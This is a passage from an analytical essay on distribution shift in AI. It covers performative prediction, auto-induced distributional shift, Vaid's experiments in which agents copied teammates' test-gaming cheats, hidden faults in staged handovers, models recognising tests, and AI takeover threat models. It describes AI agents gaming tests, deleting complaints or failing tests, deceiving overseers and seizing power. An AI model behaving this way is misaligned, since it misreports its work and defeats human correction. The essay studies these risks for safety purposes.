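In the general case, ε is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in θ. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Roughly, the theorem requires that the model not influence the world too strongly and that the loss have a simple bowl shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. The loss of a large neural network does not have that shape, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for language models.

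Retraining can also lead from one wrong prediction to another, however often it is repeated. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and every driver believes it. When it predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The developers retrain it on data from the clear road, so it predicts no jam, and everyone drives there and the road jams.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. At a stable point, a model correctly describes a world it helped to make, but people may still dislike that world. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best available model, and discusses a case in which retraining settles on the worst model.

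This complicates the critics' premise that developers can retrain a system when its circumstances change, because the new version changes them again. The effect seems mild for today's chatbots. When OpenAI replayed old conversations, it found that what people asked shifted only slightly from one GPT-5 model to the next, which suggests a small ε, at least over a few months.

### The incentive to change one's inputs

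The news site could achieve a lower error than it has at its stable point. If it predicted that 90% of fans would click, 80% would. That prediction is too high, but its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because clicks are easier to predict when 80% of fans click than when 76.7% do. Simple retraining never finds this solution because each round treats the existing data as fixed.

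Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when a learner finds such solutions. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call the incentive to change users hidden if the learner does not act on it. The danger is that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure may cause the learner to start acting on it.

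In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In a second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating earns more in the next. The learner is set to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect.

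Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often failed both tests. A learner that happened to sacrifice its present score for an easier future did well later, so the procedure copied it. The reward had not changed, and no individual learner was looking ahead. Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed the second test in three of five runs even without population-based training, because it did not separate the effects of its current move from those of the previous one.

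They also built a toy news service in which showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and people who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker ones apparently could not exploit the chance to change users' interests. They had built the influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how strong it is in real news feeds.

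Their remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

The remedy would be hard to apply to an AI agent, whose purpose is to change its surroundings. A coding agent has to edit files and then work with the edited files. Its developers rely on the reward to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but the reward can fail to penalise an unwelcome change, such as deleting a failing test.

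### More options, same preferences

An agent's behaviour can also change completely when neither its preferences nor its old options have changed. Let U(x) be how much the agent likes option x, and let V(x) be how good that option is for its user. The agent always picks the available option with the highest U. A new option can never leave it with a lower U, since it can ignore the option, but V can fall by any amount. For example:

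| Option | Agent's preference, U | Value to the user, V |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work | 3 | 3 |
| Careful work | 8 | 8 |
| Careless work, with the complaints deleted | 10 | 0 |

Before the agent has access to the complaints file, it does careful work every time. Its developers could watch it make this choice a million times and still not know whether it cares about the user or about avoiding complaints. Once it gains access, it deletes the complaints.

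Contraception had a similar effect. A couple might most like to have sex without having another baby, but would rather have the baby than abstain. Without contraception, they have a large family and look just like a couple who wanted one. They have a small family once contraception is available, even though their preferences haven't changed.

Additional options can be beneficial. A doctor who cares about patients will use a new vaccine to save more of them. The outcome is bad only if some new option scores high on U and low on V, but the more options an agent has, the more likely that at least one does. A capable agent can also invent options, and it will look for ones that score high on U.

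Yudkowsky and Soares take this idea further in a thought experiment about a future treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer. They expect that many parents would be delighted and some would hold out at first, but that nearly everyone would accept the treatment once it was cheap and reliable. Human genes would then disappear, even though parents loved their children as much as ever. They conclude that an AI that cared about friendliness only as humans care about genetic fitness would eventually invent something that satisfied its preferences without being friendly, just as these children would satisfy their parents without carrying their genes.

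The thought experiment is a convincing argument that loving one's children is different from wanting to spread one's genes, even though the two have nearly always led to the same actions. It is weaker as a forecast about AI, since developers, unlike natural selection, can train a mind that already has the relevant concept. Yudkowsky and Soares also overstate their case when they write that humanity has accepted every technology that gave it more of what it likes. Many people refuse addictive drugs, and governments ban them, because people also care about what they would lose to such pleasures. An AI with several drives might likewise turn down an option that served only one of them.

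### The story of Ev

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn throughout life, and adds innate drives for sensible reasons. For example, injuries hurt, and sweet food is rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, makes some adjustments, and then leaves them alone until the present day.

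Evolved human drives now lead to behavior that would have been hard to predict. The urge to explore evolved because it led people to learn about their local area, but some people now stay indoors and explore video games. Others care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Some even dislike their evolved drives and take drugs to change them, such as Ozempic to reduce their appetite.

The story avoids Pope's objection that evolution designed a learning system instead of training a mind, because Ev designs a learning system too. She corresponds to the AI's developers, a human's lifetime of learning to the AI's training, and human adults to trained AIs. Ev chooses the rewards deliberately and still fails to foresee what people will come to want. But the story assumes that she never comes back, and a designer who returned every few years could have reacted to the first ice cream. Byrnes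 thinks some AIs will probably eventually act on their own and invent technology without people's detailed knowledge or approval. The comparison is much weaker if developers can prevent that.

A commenter replying to Byrnes points out that much of human behavior has stayed the same. For example, people still avoid pain and injury, although they now watch for cars instead of leopards. The commenter expects that a well-trained AI would likewise do some wild and unexpected things but would not kill people, because nearly all AI training would discourage killing very strongly.

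Fear of injury probably carried over so well because pain responds to damaged tissue, whatever the cause. A burn from an electric stove hurts as much as a burn from a campfire. The fear works less well when the damage is painless at first, and many early X-ray workers ruined their hands before they understood the danger. Sweetness is a less direct signal than pain, because it indicates a property that used to accompany nourishment. So the commenter could be right about an AI that had learned to care whether people live, however the threat to them arises. An AI that had learned only to avoid the kinds of harm in its training might not recognise a new kind, and Yudkowsky argues that developers could not safely test for this.

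### How far AI changes its own surroundings today

The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents working in teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, and an automatic check marked each entry as accepted if it passed all the visible tests.

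Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and instructions, so the difference came from what other agents had added to the record. This is a small-scale example of self-induced shift, because the team changed the conditions its own members worked in.

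Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats went on to cheat. The record may have influenced agents both by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing them how to do it.

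Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

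These teams changed only a shared file, which is a long way from the transformation that Yudkowsky and Soares envisage. Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were of one kind. The habit did not always last, either. Cheating often carried over to another problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier and 32% if they had not. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect depends on the model as well as on its surroundings.

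AI also changes the text that later models learn from, since people post a great deal of AI-written text online. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Quality declined, and rare content disappeared first. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding the new text to the original human text, rather than replacing it, could prevent the decline.

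Even without such a decline, the feedback could magnify a bias. Suppose that 10% of answers in human text are flattering, that a share s of each new model's training text comes from the previous model, and that post-training always adds 5 percentage points of flattery. The rate then settles at

10 + 5/(1 − s) per cent.

This is 15% if models learn only from human text, 20% if half the text comes from the previous model, and 60% if 90% does. The calculation assumes that developers neither filter the text nor change the post-training, though they could do either. The effect it describes is an accidental by-product of AI use, more like pollution than a beaver's dam.

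AI agents come closest to deliberate construction when they work on AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's coding agents contribute to its research. In October, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

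At these rates, agents could not carry out a long research project alone. If each step had a 46% chance of success and nobody corrected mistakes, only about one project in 50 would get through five steps. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

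The agents in OpenAI's figures work on tasks that people assign them. If agents also chose the training data, rewards and tests, they would be building the environment that shapes their successors, and could do so far faster than farmers changed the conditions of human evolution.

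## Situations that cannot be rehearsed in advance

Developers can give an agent new tools a few at a time and watch what it does with them. They cannot safely give it the power to overrule them and then wait to see whether it does. The best reply to the critics of the evolutionary comparison concentrates on this situation. It doesn't require deployment to be full of surprises, and it has four premises:

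1. Advanced AI will at some point have real power that it lacked in training.
2. Its preferences may then be best served by actions it never had reason to take before.
3. Developers cannot stage a convincing rehearsal, because a capable system can tell a test from the real thing.
4. If the AI misuses its power, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

Most of this argument comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argues that training tasks must be practical to repeat many times and that failing at them must be survivable. A model can fail a million times at a practice problem but not at a huge engineering project, so the project will be far from anything in training even if practising it would hurt nobody. He also thinks some temptations cannot be faithfully reproduced in advance. An AI first seriously considers replacing its developers when it fully expects to succeed, and he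 doubts that training it to refuse in a toy version of that situation would make it refuse in the real one.

A commenter on Gillen's post says that humans went from having few options and little ability to alter their world to having many options and the ability to remake it. An AI that went from answering questions to running its own technology would go through the same change. The commenter objects that the comparison with animal breeding leaves this out, because a dog never acquires its breeder's powers. The commenter also thinks it "essentially guaranteed" that such an AI would find better ways to satisfy its preferences without people. That goes too far, since an AI that cared about people would reject most of those ways.

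### First critical tries

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it had the wrong aims. He doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle. He thinks that if people could go back and try again after every disaster, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas worked.

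The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, uses the phrase more exactly, tying it to the first moment when AI has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, people are no longer protected by the AI's inability to take over and are safe only if it chooses not to. They may not notice when that moment comes, and each more powerful system built later brings another critical try.

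Carlsmith points out that a critical try, in which failure leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, is not alarming by itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Engineers did so when they landed astronauts on the Moon, because they had learned enough from work in which less was at stake. So the dispute is about how much developers can learn from weaker AI systems before a stronger one can take over.

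Yudkowsky's critics have often accused him of denying that they can learn anything. A commenter on his *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defended him by saying he has always asked whether people will learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany. The German army went around the main forts in 1940, and France fell within weeks, with no chance to build a better line. Still, having a single attempt makes failure permanent without making it likely. As another commenter pointed out, every war gives both sides only one attempt, and Germany's succeeded.

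A third commenter suggests measuring how "firsty" an attempt is by how little it resembles all previous attempts combined, which is a question about distribution shift. People could survive a long series of AI systems, each much like the last, and then build one that was lethal and unlike its predecessors.

### Ten small steps or one large one

Critics of the first premise expect AI to gain power in many small steps, and developers to observe and retrain it after each one. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to run its network, but the AI has a fault that would be disastrous if it controlled the whole network. The company can hand over the network all at once or in ten equal stages. Before each handover, engineers review the AI's behaviour and have a 30% chance of finding and repairing the fault.

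With a single handover, the fault has a 70% chance of surviving the only review. With ten, it has to survive ten reviews, and the chance of that is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%.

Small steps therefore make disaster about 25 times less likely, even though each review is poor. But this assumes that the reviews are independent, that every repair works and that the fault appears early. The next table relaxes the last two assumptions.

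| Assumption | Fault survives one large handover | Fault survives ten small handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Each review has a 30% chance of finding any fault, and every repair works | 70% | 2.8% |
| Each review has a 30% chance of finding any fault, but one repair in ten only hides it from later reviews | 73% | 12.5% |
| One fault in five gives no sign until the AI controls the whole network | 76% | 22% |
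| No fault gives any sign until the AI controls the whole network | 100% | 100% |

If a share q of faults stays hidden until the end, and each of n reviews has a chance c of finding any other fault, the chance that a fault survives is

q + (1 − q)(1 − c)ⁿ.

Adding steps shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves q unchanged. If one fault in five is hidden, even a thousand reviews would leave a 20% chance of disaster. A fault that survived ten reviews would have a 90% chance of being hidden, so a long clean record would provide little information about hidden faults.

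The size of q therefore matters most. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, argues that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers a chance to catch them and improve their methods. Cheating models have already given developers such chances. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear later. In *AGI Ruin*, he supposes that deliberate deception appears about halfway through the sequence of superintelligence problems, so about half of them would first appear in systems already able to deceive. He presents this as an uninformed guess, and nobody has measured the actual share. Developers know from the failures they have caught so far that some faults appear early, but they can't tell from those failures what share do not.

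Repairs are also less dependable than the first row of the table implies, because some corrected models still misbehave when a question resembles their bad training data. A company may also find a fault and not fix it. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which it later did. The authorities judged the technical fix too expensive for such a risk and relied on instructions to the operators, whose control panel did not display the value they most needed to watch.

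The company can still take the network back after any of the first nine handovers, but after the tenth and final one it may need the AI's cooperation to do so, even though that step looked no larger than the rest.

### Whether good motives would carry over

The second premise is only that an AI's preferences *may* be best served in a new way. Critics reply that motives learned in many different situations will probably extend to this one too. During training, an AI might have had thousands of chances to profit at someone's expense, such as by padding an invoice or reading a private message, and been rewarded only when it declined. A single motive, concern for people, would explain all these refusals. An AI that had learned such concern would have no reason to abandon it when it became powerful.

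Pessimists answer that training cannot distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that behaves well only while people can stop it. In CoinRun, researchers could separate the competing goals by moving the coin. To separate these two motives, developers would need cases in which nobody could stop the AI. A chance to pad an invoice unobserved is a weak substitute, since the AI stands to gain little and could still be caught later.

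Human history offers some support for both sides. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army in 1783, while many other generals have used their armies to take power. Nobody could have tested them beforehand by making them dictators. But Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. People who trust a president therefore rely partly on the soldiers, judges and officials who could refuse an order, as well as on the president's good character, but a sufficiently powerful AI might not need anyone's cooperation.

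The possibility that good motives carry over to new situations is a strong objection to the claim that disaster is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting its probability above 98%. The possibility is a much weaker reason for confidence that things will go well, because it depends on which motives training has produced, and developers cannot yet identify those reliably.

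### What an imperfect rehearsal can reveal

Tests can be useful even if an AI recognises most of them. Suppose a faulty AI behaves well in every test it recognises and badly in all others. If it recognises 90% of tests, 50 independent tests have a 99.5% chance of exposing it. If it recognises 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. Testing can therefore work well for one generation of models and poorly for the next, and the newest models seem better than their predecessors at recognising tests.

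Some rehearsals, such as OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, are already convincing. An AI that could never be sure whether an opportunity to seize power was real might also decline a real one outside tests. The third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about every kind of power.

The claim that a situation cannot be rehearsed is more plausible when the situation is an AI having the power to overrule everyone. OpenAI could base its simulations on real sessions, but there is no record of an AI holding that much power. The commenter on Gillen's post compares testing an AI's behaviour in that position to testing how someone would behave as emperor of the galaxy. The person would not believe the scenario, so their behaviour in it would reveal little. An AI that knew how weak it was might be equally sceptical.

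Inspecting a model's internals avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what the model believes about its situation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places much of their remaining hope in interpretability. If developers could see an AI's plans going wrong before it acted, they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one.

Yudkowsky raised two objections in 2022 to relying on tools that inspect a model's thoughts. Developers could learn that one system is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a stronger system that isn't. And if they train a model until the tool finds nothing wrong, they partly reward harmless thoughts and partly harmful ones that the tool cannot detect. Developers can avoid the second problem by using the tool only to check models and never to train them. The first is harder to avoid, though a warning is still valuable if developers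 stop in response.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for early advanced systems that relies on such warnings. Bumpers along the gutters of a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball on course until it hits some pins. Similarly, developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them find and correct a misaligned model, instead of counting on getting its aims right the first time. Several safeguards are better than one if they miss different faults. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all missed the same ones. An AI's ability to recognise tests could make several checks fail at once.

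### Many systems under many overseers

The fourth premise is true almost by definition once an AI can defeat everyone who might correct it. Critics reply that no single AI has to reach that position. If many companies and governments run many systems, the other systems can contain one that misbehaves, and people can learn from what it did.

Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards, but he distinguishes four ways AI could still have a decisive advantage. In the simplest, one AI could take over alone. In another, no single AI could take over, but a coordinated group could. In the remaining two, many systems might seek power without coordinating, over either a short period or a long one, until people had lost control.

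People could prevent the first of these by keeping power spread widely enough, but they may need AI to do it. Defending a bank against an extremely capable AI hacker, for example, might take an equally capable AI defender. If people came to depend on AI for most of their protection, the AIs protecting them might together have power that none of them had alone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate with one another and not with humanity, so setting them against each other would stop working.

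Carlsmith regards that danger as serious but not inevitable. Systems that oppose one another may have no way to coordinate. Simpler tools that don't pursue goals could do some of the guarding, and so could people. Time between failures also helps. If one system misbehaves in March and another in September, people may have recovered from the first before the second begins, but they might not if the two were days apart.

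A war or natural disaster could give many systems the same opportunity at once, and one system's attempt could encourage others. Vaid's agents, for instance, copied a teammate's cheat without planning to. Copies of the same model would also share its faults, so a thousand copies at separate companies may provide less protection than a few systems trained in different ways.

### A wait before the next model

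The argument from small steps depends on having time to examine each step. AI could remove that time by speeding up its own development, since a model much better at AI research could begin building its successor before anyone knew the model's own faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

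Amodei made a more specific proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines possible legislation. In a passage quoted in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Amodei describes a range of ways AI can help build AI. At one end, a model writes code to filter training data, which Anthropic has allowed for years. At the other, models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

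To keep companies away from that extreme, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Its researchers could keep using the previous model, whose faults they would know better, while others examined the new one. The equivalent for the electricity company would be a rule guaranteeing engineers two or three months for each review. A longer review might raise the chance of finding an ordinary fault, but it would not help with a fault that was undetectable until the end.

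The wait would limit how quickly one step follows another but not how large each step is. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a limit on size on the same day as Amodei's essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

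Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could grow. Even a wait of 60 to 90 days might not delay dangerous AI by much. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though with wide uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with a model only slightly behind. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two.

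Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would rather pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

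David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's whole plan, which also includes risk assessments and outside audits. According to VandeHei and Allen, he calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies can afford and their smaller rivals cannot. He argues that a large laboratory can spread the fixed costs over a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is a reasonable objection to auditing every model, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

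Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks argued in September for relying on product liability instead of government approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage in which Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that someone could sue them for, such as a faulty medical answer. It is a poor safeguard against an AI takeover, because there might be no court left to hear the case.
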